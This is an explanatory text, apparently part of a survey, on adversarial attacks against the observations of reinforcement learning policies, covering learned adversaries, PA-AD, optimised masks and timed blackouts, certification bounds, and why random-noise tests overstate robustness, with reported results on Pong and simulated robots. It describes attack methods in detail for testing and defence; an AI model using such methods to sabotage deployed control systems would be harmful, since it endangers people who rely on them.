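The attack is *black-box* because it only has to run the tested policy many times and needs no gradients from it. FGSM, PGD and MAD use the network's parameters, which makes them *white-box* attacks. For policies with memory, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary a memory too.

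The trained adversary isn't guaranteed to be optimal, and Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing it. But it was much stronger than its predecessors against standard policies. Robust Sarsa, an earlier attack, nearly stopped the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant, which still earned small positive returns. The trained adversary made them run backwards, for returns of −660 and −872.

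### Short-sighted and far-sighted attacks

The grid of squares and traps from the 2021 paper shows what planning adds to an attack. The agent earns one point at the target, which ends the game, and loses one point at a trap, which does not. An attack on the next action alone would need only to cause a wrong turn. The solved adversary steers the agent to a trap and keeps it there, so the agent's losses have no limit.

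Zhang and colleagues then held this adversary fixed and computed a policy with memory to play against it. The new policy, whose controller had eight internal states, earned close to the maximum reward. That doesn't make it robust, because the adversary was optimal against the old policy and, once fixed, is a source of noise with known probabilities. Finding the new policy's worst case would require solving for a new adversary.

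Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks that treat each step separately "myopic". They prove that each of four common types of heuristic attack misses the strongest adversary in some situations. They also note that when observations are images, the learned adversary's network has to choose a change for every pixel, which is an enormous space to explore by trial and error.

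Their own method, PA-AD, splits the work between a *director* and an *actor*. The director is a learned network that decides how the policy's behaviour should change, and the actor is an optimiser that looks for a false reading to bring that change about. If the tested policy always takes its top-rated action, the director only has to name a target action $\hat{a}$. The actor then solves

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \Big( \pi(\hat{a} \mid \hat{s}) - \max_{a \neq \hat{a}} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \Big),$$

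which pushes the target action's rating as far as possible above those of its rivals. For the cart, the director might choose "turn left" two seconds before a shelf comes into range, and the actor would work out which sensor values produce a left turn. If the policy picks actions at random, the director instead outputs a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always lies at this outer limit, so the director loses nothing by considering only the largest shifts.

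The director's task is much smaller than the original one. The Atari video games used in these tests have at most 18 actions, whereas each screen has thousands of pixels. In Pong, where the score runs from −21 to 21, a standard policy won 21–0 on clean images. With a budget of 0.0002 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary learned adversary only reduced its score to 20, but PA-AD reduced it to −21 with the same number of training steps. A tester who had used only the first attack might have called the policy robust. (The budget is about a twentieth of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the attacker would need access to the numbers after the software rescales them. A change to the screen itself would disappear in rounding.)

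The proof that PA-AD can reach the optimum assumes that the actor solves its problem exactly and that the director learns the best policy, but neither is certain in practice. The table shows the average returns that Sun and colleagues report for four policies, with the same budget across each row. SA-PPO is a training method that penalises a policy for changing its actions when its readings change slightly. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot.

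| Task and training | Clean | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, standard | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| HalfCheetah, standard | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Hopper, trained against PA-AD | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |

PA-AD is usually, but not always, the strongest of the four attacks. The policy in the last row had trained against PA-AD and performed fairly well under it, but the older learned adversary cut its return by more than half.

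### Optimised masks and shuffles

Gradient attacks nudge readings within a small range. An attacker can also hide readings, and the random mask then becomes an optimised one. Let $c$ hold the fill values, and let $m$ be a list of zeros and ones in which a one marks a hidden reading. If the attacker can hide at most $k$ of the $d$ readings, the perturbation set is

$$B_k(s) = \Big\{\, m \odot c + (1 - m) \odot s \;:\; m \in \{0,1\}^d,\ \sum_i m_i \le k \,\Big\},$$

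where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The gradient gives a first estimate of the harm from hiding reading $i$, namely $(c_i - s_i)\,\partial L / \partial s_i$. But replacing three metres with zero is a large jump, and a slope is only reliable for small changes, so the attacker should also run the policy on the most promising masks.

The cart has eight readings. With $k = 2$, a tester can try all 37 possible masks, including the one that hides nothing. For the tokamak's 114 magnetic sensors, there are about 68 trillion ways to hide exactly ten. A *greedy* search first hides the sensor whose loss does the most damage, then repeatedly adds the sensor that does the most further damage. This takes 1,095 trials, but it can fail when sensors are redundant. If losing either of two sensors is harmless but losing both is fatal, the search may miss the pair because hiding the first does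 no damage.

The choice of which values to corrupt matters even without full masking. Huang and colleagues did the most damage to game-playing policies with large changes to a few pixels. An attacker can also choose when to interfere. Zhang and colleagues describe work from 2017 in which Lin and colleagues let the adversary attack only some of the steps in an episode, and planned the attacks to lure the agent into a chosen state. A blackout test based on this idea would remove the 20 per cent of observations that matter most instead of a random 20 per cent. For the cart, those would probably be the observations just before a turn next to a shelf.

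The lemma applies unchanged to masks if the limit is set per step, because the adversary's action is then the choice of mask. If the limit covers the whole episode, the adversary's state must also include the remaining budget, because the adversary needs it to decide whether to use a blackout now or save it.

None of the attacks described so far optimises a shuffle, but an optimised shuffle can be defined in a similar way. The perturbation set contains every permitted rearrangement of the true reading, and the adversary chooses the one that leads to the lowest return. In the cooking game from the previous section, the adversary would choose which of the window's 49 squares shows the partner, perhaps a doorway that the agent is about to use.

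Gradients give little direct help in finding harmful shuffles, because two readings are either swapped or not. The cart's eight readings have 40,320 possible orders. A search can try all of them at a single step, but not every sequence of orders over an episode. A search that needs less computation would test all 28 swaps of two readings, keep the most harmful one, and repeat. An adversary trained with the loop above could plan its shuffles over the whole episode.

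### Keeping the worst of many random draws

Suppose a tester draws 100 random sensor masks from a fixed distribution, runs the cart with each, and reports the lowest average return. The tester drew the masks without regard to the policy, but selected the reported one for the harm it caused. That mask is an optimised perturbation, and the procedure is an attack, though usually a weak one. Reporting the average over all 100 masks would still be an ordinary random test.

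Random sampling is a weak way to search for the most harmful perturbations. By the rule of three, 100 draws have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the most harmful 3 per cent of the distribution. The same chance of including one from the worst millionth would require about three million draws. Gradient-based search and adversary training can find harmful perturbations more efficiently because they use the result of each trial to improve the next, which random sampling does not do.

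The tester can also draw whole strategies at random, for example by giving random weights to neural networks that turn each true state into a false reading. Unlike a fixed mask, such a network can adapt the perturbation to the state. Keeping the most harmful of 100 such networks is a legitimate attack and is useful when gradients are unavailable, but random weights are unlikely to produce a planned attack.

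Choosing the lowest of many averages also introduces a bias. Suppose 150 attackers are all equally strong, and the tester measures each over 50 episodes whose returns have a standard deviation of 500. Each average then has a standard error of about 71 points, and the lowest of the 150 will typically be about 185 points below the true value by luck alone. To remove the bias, the tester can run the chosen attacker again on fresh episodes and report only the average from those. The same problem arises when the attackers are trained networks.

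### What a failed attack shows

Every attack uses some strategy $\nu$ within the perturbation set, and the worst case is the minimum over all of them. So, apart from sampling error,

$$J_B(\pi) \le J_\nu(\pi).$$

The return under an attack is an upper bound on the worst-case return. If an attack lowers the cart's average from 100 points to 10, the worst case is 10 or lower, so the policy is certainly fragile. But the worst case could still be anything up to 95 when the average stays at 95. The SA-PPO policy for Ant scored 2,511 points under the strongest attack of early 2021. Later that year, PA-AD lowered the same policy's score to −1,296 with the same budget.

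The same reasoning applies to Ahmed's defended policies. The two training methods raised the lowest success rate across 21 attack and noise settings from 2.5 per cent to 59.2 and 77.5 per cent. These gains hold for the attacks tried, but FGSM and PGD attack each step separately, and a learned adversary that plans a collision several steps ahead might do more damage.

An attack can fail even when the policy is not robust. One cause is *gradient masking*, in which harmful readings exist but the gradient does not lead to them. For example, if a policy gives its top action a probability of 0.9999999, the computer may round that to exactly 1, and the gradient of $-\log \pi(a^* \mid \hat{s})$ becomes zero. FGSM then leaves the reading unchanged, even if a slightly different reading would make the policy choose a different action. A tester can often avoid this rounding problem by using the network's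 raw scores instead of the probabilities.

A value-based attack also relies on a value function that may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that the attack fails if $Q$ is poorly learned or its gradients are obscured. They also point out that some training methods provide only a state-value function $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$. The false reading with the lowest $V$ represents a bad situation, but it may not make the policy act badly. For example, a cart may drive more carefully if a false reading shows that it is about to hit a shelf.

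One attack of this family raised the return. A Hopper policy that had trained against a learned adversary averaged 2,559 points on clean readings and 3,497 under the critic attack. The difference is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The learned adversary reduced the same policy's average to 976. If a policy's return rises under attack, the tester should suspect that the attack is weak before concluding that the policy is robust.

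Researchers respond to these problems with *adaptive attacks*, which they design or train for the particular policy under test and its defences. If the gradients look unreliable, the tester can use a learned adversary, which doesn't need them. Another option is a *transfer attack*. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the tested policy from 100 episodes of its behaviour, ran MAD on the imitator, and passed the resulting readings to the original. On the standard HalfCheetah policy this gave a return of 1,637, slightly lower than the 1,836 from MAD with direct access. On Hopper the transfer attack was clearly weaker, with a return of 2,234 against 1,410 for direct MAD.

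More steps and restarts are worth trying, but they only correct for a search that stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues extended PGD from 10 steps to 50 against their most robust Atari policies and saw no further loss. This suggests that 10 steps were enough for PGD, but it provides little evidence about attacks with a different objective.

### Tuning the adversary

A learned adversary is also trained by reinforcement learning, and that training can go badly. A learning rate that is too high or too low may produce an adversary that barely lowers the policy's return. The tester then sees a high return and cannot tell from that number alone whether the policy is robust or the adversary is weak.

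The usual precaution is to train many adversaries with different settings and report the strongest. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 for each policy in 2021, plus 30 value functions for Robust Sarsa. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a study from September 2026, went much further. They describe all three of their attacks as sensitive to the choice of settings, and used 2,328 attackers against each policy they report:

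| Attack | Combinations of settings | Attackers, with three random seeds each | CPU-hours per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
| Learned adversary | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

Andam and colleagues attacked 24 policies, one for each combination of eight training methods and three simulated robots. The attacks took about 33,168 CPU-hours, or nearly four years on a single processor, excluding the time spent training the policies and running the preliminary attacks that helped to select them. In the preliminary stage, they tried 40 Robust Sarsa attackers on each candidate policy and discarded the policies that did poorly. This saved a good deal of computation, because one successful attack is enough to reject a policy and only the survivors need the longer search.

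Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three attacks and the one that needs the least computation, produced the lowest return for 13 of the 24 policies. The learned adversary did so for eight and PA-AD, the newest, for three, although PA-AD had more than half of the attackers. Many of the differences were small, but one Walker2d policy scored 1,603 under PA-AD, compared with 2,667 under Robust Sarsa and 3,108 under the learned adversary. On HalfCheetah, the learned adversary reduced another policy's score to 3,728, while it stayed above 4,500 under both Robust Sarsa and PA-AD. A tester who ran any one family of attacks alone would have overestimated some of these policies.

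Even a search with 2,328 attackers gives only an upper bound on worst-case return. Andam and colleagues also report interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes. This makes the figures less sensitive to outliers, but it can hide an attack that causes a complete collapse in one episode out of ten. Their best Walker2d policy has an interquartile mean of 4,849 under Robust Sarsa with a standard deviation of about 2,000, so some episodes probably went much worse than that mean.

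### Certificates

Unlike a search, a certificate proves that no perturbation in the set can push the policy's performance below some level. It therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case that doesn't depend on how well anyone searches for perturbations.

The cart's steering score is −0.25, and a budget of $\epsilon$ can raise it by at most $1.5\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.15$ the score can reach at most −0.025, so the cart steers right whatever the attacker does. For a neural network, finding the exact limits usually requires too much computation. Programs instead calculate a range guaranteed to contain every output the network could give for readings in $B(s)$. If the lowest possible rating of the preferred action is above the highest possible rating of every other action, the choice is certified. The calculated range is often wider than the true one, so failure to certify an action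 doesn't show that an attack exists.

Zhang and colleagues report the share of actions during play that they could certify in this way. Their Pong results show how large the gap between attack results and certification can be. A standard policy lost every point under PGD, while a policy they had trained with PGD won every point under the same attack. They could certify none of either policy's actions. The attack clearly separates the two policies, but the PGD-trained policy's true worst case could be anything from a 21–0 win to a 21–0 defeat.

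If every action in a clean episode is certified, the attacker cannot change that episode. The first action stays the same, so the next true state does too, and so on for each later step. This assumes that the policy has no memory and always takes its top-rated action, and that the environment's chance events are the same with and without the attack. If even one action is uncertified, the guarantee ends at that step, because the attacker may be able to change the action and lead the agent into states that the clean episode never visited.

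To certify the return of a policy whose actions can change, a tester needs a bound on how much those changes could cost. Zhang and colleagues derived one in 2020, and Andam and colleagues later corrected an error in its constant. The corrected version is

$$J(\pi) - J_B(\pi) \le \frac{2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)\Big],$$

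where both returns are discounted, $J(\pi)$ is the return on clean readings, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and the average is over the states the policy visits on clean readings. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that the false reading moves from some actions to others.

The guarantee is valid but usually very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible discounted return is 100, and the constant in front of the average is 20,000. If false readings can shift one per cent of the probability on average, the bound allows a loss of 200, twice the highest possible return. The bound is informative only when the average shift is below half a per cent. For a policy that always takes its top-rated action, this requires that the attacker be unable to change the action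 in more than 99.5 per cent of visited states, with early steps counting for more because of the discounting.

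## Why surviving random masks and shuffles does not show adversarial robustness

A tester who finds that a policy keeps most of its return under random corruption may conclude that it would also keep most of its return under attack. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. The policy's return held up, on average, over the masks and shuffles that the tester sampled.
2. Those samples represent the worst that masks and shuffles of the same kind can do.
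3. Masks and shuffles of that kind include whatever an attacker would use.

Therefore, the policy's return would hold up under attack.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but a random test gives evidence only for the first. The other two are usually false for a policy with more than a few inputs, because random samples tend to miss the most harmful masks and an attacker isn't limited to masks or shuffles.

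### Sampled masks and the worst mask

An average can be far above the lowest value that goes into it. For example, a larger version of the warehouse cart might have fifty readings, five of them from duplicate front distance sensors. The policy brakes when any of the five reports an obstacle, and a blanked sensor reports open space. If four of the five are hidden, the remaining one still triggers the brakes, but if all five are hidden, the cart hits the first shelf in its path.

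A tester who hides exactly five of the fifty readings in each run has

$$\binom{50}{5} = 2{,}118{,}760$$

masks to choose from, and only one of them is fatal. If the tester draws 10,000 masks at random, the chance of missing the fatal one every time is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2{,}118{,}760}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.995.$$

The tester would need about 6.3 million draws for a 95 per cent chance of drawing it at least once. That is three times the number needed to try every mask once, because random draws repeat some masks.

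Even a lucky draw would hardly show in the average. Suppose that no mask raises the return and that the worst mask has probability $p$ under the test distribution. The worst mask then contributes $p$ times its own loss to the average loss, so

$$\text{worst loss} \le \frac{\text{average loss}}{p}.$$

With $p = 1/2{,}118{,}760$, an average loss of a tenth of a point is compatible with a worst loss of more than 200,000 points. For a cart that earns about 100 points a run, the average therefore puts no useful limit on the worst loss.

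With redundant sensors, harm doesn't increase gradually from one mask to the next, so a sample that misses the single worst mask may contain none that is nearly as bad. By the rule of three, 10,000 draws have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the worst 0.03 per cent of masks, or about 635, but even those may do much less harm than the worst one. For example, the cart brakes in time under all 225 masks that hide four of the five front sensors and one other reading.

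Over a 100-step episode, an attacker who can hide a different set of five readings at each step has about $10^{632}$ sequences of masks to choose from.

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) trains an adversary to choose which legal moves to take away from a player in Leduc poker, a simplified card game. The player lost 2.32 units per hand when the adversary chose the decision points, and 1.03 when the program picked the same number of decision points at random. Without masking, it lost 0.10. The results show that two masks of the same size can differ greatly in the harm they do. They don't show how a finished policy responds to hidden observations, because the experiment masked actions and the player kept training while the masks were in place.

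A second game in the same paper shows why the choice of which move to remove has to depend on the situation. A player on a 5-by-5 grid tried to reach a goal while a second player tried to intercept it. Permanently removing the "up" move had no measurable effect because the player found another route. Its average reward was 0.71, compared with 0.70 when every move was available. Removing each move at random with probability 0.3 reduced the reward to 0.04. An adversary that learned which move to remove at each position reduced it to −0.58.

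### Choosing when the blackouts fall

Timing gives an attacker a similar advantage. In the test of the cooking agent PIP, the highest blackout rate was 0.2 per step. At that rate, the chance that random blackouts cover ten particular consecutive steps is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about one in ten million. An attacker with a budget of 20 blackouts in 100 steps, the same number that the random test produces on average, can simply choose those ten steps and still have ten blackouts left. There are about $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ ways to place 20 blackouts among 100 steps, and only 81 of them put all 20 in a row.

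When Yang and colleagues paired PIP with human players, each episode lasted 120 seconds, or 1,200 steps. Random blackouts at a rate of 0.2 would blind the agent for about 240 of those steps, but the longest gap would typically be about four steps, or 0.4 seconds. An attacker who used the same 240 blackouts consecutively could blind the agent for 24 seconds.

Control engineers have proved that, in some systems, grouping the blackouts does the most harm. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal DoS Attack Scheduling in Wireless Networked Control System*, studied a controller that receives sensor readings over a radio link. An attacker can jam the link at a limited number of steps in each cycle. When a reading fails to arrive, the controller predicts the system's state from its most recent information. Prediction errors build up until the next reading arrives and removes them, so the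 attacker does the most damage by jamming consecutive steps, whatever the parameters of the linear system.

In their simulation, the attacker could jam 20 steps in each cycle of 100. Spreading the jams evenly left the controller's average cost almost unchanged, but jamming 20 steps in a row raised it sharply. The size of the effect follows from their formula for the error in the controller's estimate. The table gives the expected squared error, summed over one cycle, when each jam has a 35 per cent chance of blocking the reading.

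| Placement of the 20 jams | Total expected squared error |
|---|---|
| All isolated | 7 |
| Two blocks of ten | 154 |
| One block of twenty | 2,542 |

The simulated system is an extreme case because any error in the estimate doubles at each step without a reading. A system that settles down by itself would show a smaller difference.

The best jamming schedule also depends on what the attacker wants to damage. In *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2018) considered a link that loses packets at random even without jamming. To maximize the error at the end of a run, the attacker should save every jam for the final steps. The final error depends only on how long ago the last packet arrived, so any jam before that packet has no effect on it.

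These results concern linear systems whose controllers know the system's equations, not trained policies. For the cart, losing observations for two seconds in an empty aisle may do less harm than losing three observations at a corner. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes "strategically-timed" attacks, which target only a few chosen steps, as harder to notice than an attack on every step.

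### Perturbations that are neither masks nor shuffles

Testing every mask and every shuffle would remove the sampling problem, but the policy could still fail under a different kind of perturbation. Suppose a policy averages 10,000 readings and turns right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. It counts a masked reading as zero and still divides the total by 10,000. At one step the readings have an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so each reading alone is mostly noise, but together they clearly favour turning right.

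The table shows how five disturbances affect this policy. The size of each change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the readings.

| Disturbance | Size of the change | New average | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask a random 20 per cent of readings | 45 | About 0.08 | Right |
| Shuffle all readings | 141 | 0.10 | Right |
| Shift each reading by 0.11, up or down at random | 11 | 0.10, give or take 0.001 | Right |
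| Shift every reading down by 0.11 | 11 | −0.01 | Left |
| Mask the 2,000 highest readings | 70 | About −0.20 | Left |

Random masking removes about a fifth of the total, so the average falls to about 0.08. The exact value depends on which readings the mask hides, but its standard deviation is only 0.004. The action would reverse only if the value fell twenty standard deviations below its expected value, which in practice never happens.

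Shuffling the readings cannot change their average, so the random test does represent the worst case for shuffles, and the policy is adversarially robust to every rearrangement. But this robustness does not protect it against a small shift. Lowering every reading by 0.11, about a ninth of the normal spread, makes the average negative and sends the policy the wrong way, a failure that no number of shuffle tests would produce.

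The last row of the table shows that sampling also fails to represent the worst mask. If the readings follow a bell curve, hiding the highest 2,000 lowers the average to about −0.20. Hiding the highest 5 per cent reverses the action, even though hiding a random 20 per cent leaves it unchanged.

Adding random shifts to the test wouldn't find the problem either. When each reading moves up or down by $\epsilon$ independently, the upward and downward shifts mostly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the average of $d$ readings falls by $t$ or more:

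$$\Pr(\text{average falls by at least } t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2\epsilon^2}\right).$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, $t = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.11$, the limit is below $10^{-1{,}794}$. But a gradient attack finds the harmful shift in one step. Every reading has the same positive slope, so the fast gradient sign method lowers all of them by the full budget.

### The square-root-of-dimension gap

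The factor of 100 between the coordinated shift and the typical random one is the square root of 10,000, the number of readings. The same relation holds for any policy that acts on the sign of a weighted sum

$$f(s) = w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_d s_d + b.$$

An attacker who can move every reading by $\epsilon$ moves each one in the direction that its weight makes harmful, so all the effects add up. Random signs make the effects partly cancel:

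$$\text{coordinated change} = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad \text{standard deviation of random change} = \epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The ratio of the two is largest when all the weights are equal in size, when it equals $\sqrt{d}$. If one weight dominates, the ratio is close to 1. The original cart's steering score has slopes of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1, which give a ratio of only 1.5. With a budget of 0.2, two of the eight combinations of random signs would make that cart turn into the shelf, so a random test would find the failure quickly. An image has thousands of pixels, and if many of them contribute to a decision, a random test has almost no chance of finding such a failure.

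A similar argument applies when the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each reading. The shortest change that reverses the decision points straight at the boundary between the two actions and has length $|f(s)|/\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If $u$ is a random change of length 1, its squared components add up to 1, so each is $1/d$ on average. Its effect on the score, $w \cdot u$, therefore has mean zero and standard deviation $\|w\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. This is only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the largest effect a change of length 1 can have, so a random change typically has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times longer than the shortest one to cross the boundary.

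Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2016 that the relation also holds for classifiers that are not weighted sums, such as neural networks, up to constant factors and with high probability, if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat around the input. Their theorem also covers a case between random noise and a full attack, where the attacker searches for the most harmful change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The shortest successful change is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the worst-case one.

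They checked this prediction on four image classifiers, averaging each result over 1,000 images. For subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the full number of dimensions, the averages were within 10 per cent of the predicted values. For their classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 400. Random noise therefore has to be roughly 400 times larger than the worst-case change before it alters the label, and at that size it is clearly visible. An attacker who can search only one per cent of the dimensions needs a change ten times larger than the worst case, so even a limited search removes most of the protection that high dimension gives against random noise.

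A policy that picks from a list of actions also sorts inputs into classes, so the theorem applies to each decision if the boundaries between actions are similarly flat. But Fawzi and colleagues didn't test policies, and the theorem doesn't show how much harm a wrong action does or how the effects of several wrong actions combine.

Errors can accumulate over time by the same arithmetic. Suppose the cart drives straight ahead at two metres a second, and an error of one degree in its heading reading makes it steer one degree off course. It moves about 3.5 millimetres sideways in each tenth of a second. If the error changes sign at random at every step, the sideways movements mostly cancel, and after 100 steps the cart is typically 3.5 centimetres from its intended line. If the error always has the same sign, the cart is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as far away, at 35 centimetres, which is perhaps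 far enough to hit a shelf. A test that picks the sign at random at each step has a one in $2^{99}$ chance of producing 100 errors with the same sign.

### Doyle's result in control theory

The *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller, an older example from control theory, handles random noise as well as possible but can still fail after a tiny systematic error. It regulates a linear system from noisy measurements by estimating the system's state and applying the control signal that minimises the average cost under random noise.

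Engineers had already shown that controllers with access to the full state tolerate large errors in the *gain*, the strength with which the control signal acts on the system. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers, which rely on noisy measurements, have no guaranteed tolerance for such errors.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one measurement and one control input. If the true gain is $m$ times the value that the controller assumes, the system can be stable only if

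$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

Here $d$ and $f$ are two numbers that describe the controller, not dimensions. One grows with the random noise that disturbs the system, and the other with the penalty for letting the state drift. As they increase, the permitted error in the gain shrinks towards zero.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, turned the example into a reinforcement learning problem. In their version, the optimal controller becomes unstable if the gain is just over 0.07 per cent too high or about 2 per cent too low. They then searched for a policy directly, by starting from 30,000 random settings and adjusting each one to raise its average reward. The best policy had an average cost about 8 per cent above the optimum. It was almost as fragile, with instability at a gain about 1.1 per cent too high or 3.7 per cent too low. (To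 save computation, they calculated the average reward exactly instead of estimating it from episodes, so bad luck in sampling cannot explain the fragility.)

Venkataraman and Seiler report that, in this example, designing the controller for heavier random noise that disturbs the state reduces its tolerance. Training with random changes to the gain, the same kind of error that caused the failure, widened the tolerance but lowered average performance somewhat.

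Doyle's result is a precedent for the gap but does not prove that it exists for masks and shuffles, because the result concerns errors in gain rather than false observations. The two kinds of error overlap in the simple case of a linear controller with a single sensor and a single control input. Only the product of their gains affects stability, so a sensor that reads slightly too high would destabilise the system in the same way as a slightly excessive control gain. The result also concerns stability over unlimited time, and a slow instability might do little harm within a short episode.

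### "Masks are harsher than small perturbations"

Larger changes to a policy's readings do not necessarily do more harm. In the 10,000-reading example, the random mask is four times as large as the coordinated shift, and the shuffle is nearly thirteen times as large, yet only the shift changes the action. A policy that copes with the loss of a fifth of its readings may therefore still fail when its readings are slightly wrong.

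A mask removes information, but the policy can still act well if the remaining sensors or earlier observations contain the same information. An optimised perturbation gives the policy false information that points towards a bad action, with no blank input to signal the problem. The effect of a mask can also depend on which opponent the policy faces.

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained an opponent to beat a fixed victim policy in *You Shall Not Pass*, a simulated game in which one player tries to get past another. It then masked the victim's view of the opponent by replacing the opponent's position with a typical starting value. Against an ordinary opponent, the mask made the victim worse, as expected, and the opponent's win rate rose from 47 to 78 per cent. But the mask helped the victim against the opponent trained to beat it. The normal victim lost 86 per cent of those games, while the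 masked victim won 99 per cent.

A victim that couldn't see the trained opponent's movements did far better than one that could see them accurately. The researchers concluded that the opponent won by moving in ways that produced misleading observations, not by physically blocking the victim. The example is limited because the opponent acted in the game and didn't tamper with a sensor. But it shows that losing a whole group of readings can be much less harmful than receiving readings that someone else has influenced.

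### "Worst cases are too rare to matter"

Another objection is that a failure with a probability of one in two million is not worth worrying about, which is often right when nobody selects the disturbance. Suppose the fifty-reading cart loses five random sensors in every run, which is pessimistic. In a warehouse with 10,000 runs a day, the fatal combination would occur about once every seven months. The operator may reasonably spend the safety budget on more common causes of crashes.

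This assumes that the test distribution resembles the real faults. In the 10,000-reading example, independent random shifts would all point downwards with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$. But if the sensors share a voltage reference, a drift in that reference moves every reading in the same direction.

When an attacker selects the disturbance, its probability under the test distribution does not matter. An attacker who knows which five sensors to block can block them in every run. An attack can also exploit a weakness without anyone studying the policy. The opponent in *You Shall Not Pass* was another learning program, rewarded for winning, and it found the victim's weakness by trial and error.

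An attacker with incomplete information can also do much more harm than random corruption. In one poker experiment, Kujur hid the victim's private card from the adversary, leaving it only the betting history and the public card. The victim lost 1.71 units per hand, compared with 2.30 when the adversary could see everything and 0.98 under random masking.

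## The same policies under both tests

The fifty-reading cart and the policy that averages 10,000 readings are invented examples. They show that a policy can pass a random test and fail an adversarial one, but not how large the gap is for policies that people have trained. To measure the gap, an experimenter has to measure one finished policy's return on clean observations, under random disturbance and under optimised disturbance. The comparison is fairest when both disturbances have the same budget. Six studies from 2017 to 2026 come close to this design, though most differ from it in some way.

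### Pong

Kos and Song trained a policy to play Pong from greyscale images of 42 by 42 pixels, then disturbed every frame. Uniform noise had little effect up to a strength of 0.02 and severely harmed the policy's play from 0.05 upward, but FGSM perturbations defeated it at the far smaller sizes tested, 0.001 and 0.005.

Their noise added a random amount between zero and the stated strength to each pixel, so it could only brighten the image. At strength 0.05 it raised the brightness by 0.025 on average, and this steady shift, rather than the randomness, may have caused some of the damage. Noise centred on zero might have done less harm, which would widen the gap between random noise and adversarial perturbation.

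The budgets were also unequal, but this strengthens the result because the noise had the larger one. Noise of strength 0.02 changed each pixel by 0.01 on average, ten times as much as FGSM at 0.001, and still did much less damage. The size of the gap is harder to determine because Kos and Song present the returns as curves for a single game and give no table of averages.

In a second experiment, Kos and Song varied the timing of FGSM perturbations. Perturbations of 0.001 on every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, were not very effective. Kos and Song then used the policy's own value estimate to pick the frames in which the policy was close to scoring. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage, so the difference came from the choice of frames. The every-tenth-frame schedule was not random, but like a random schedule, it did not depend on what was happening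 in the game.

### Four simulated robots at equal budgets

The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues matched random noise and attacks more closely. It tested standard policies and robustly trained SA-PPO policies on four simulated robots. For each robot, uniform random noise and every attack could change each reading by up to the same amount: 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for Ant and HalfCheetah. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. The last two columns show each disturbed return divided by the clean return.

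| Robot and training | Clean | Random noise | Learned adversary | Share kept, noise | Share kept, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 66% | 20% |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 1,076 | 73% | 29% |
| Walker2d, standard | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 | 67% | 24% |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 2,908 | 108% | 65% |
| Ant, standard | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | 93% | −15% |
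| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 2,511 | 116% | 59% |
| HalfCheetah, standard | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | 77% | −9% |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,028 | 100% | 83% |

The standard Ant policy kept 93 per cent of its return under random noise but ran backwards under the learned adversary, which had the same limit on changes to each reading. The standard HalfCheetah policy also ran backwards under the adversary, although it takes in only 17 readings, compared with Ant's 111. A gap this large between the two tests therefore does not require observations the size of an image.

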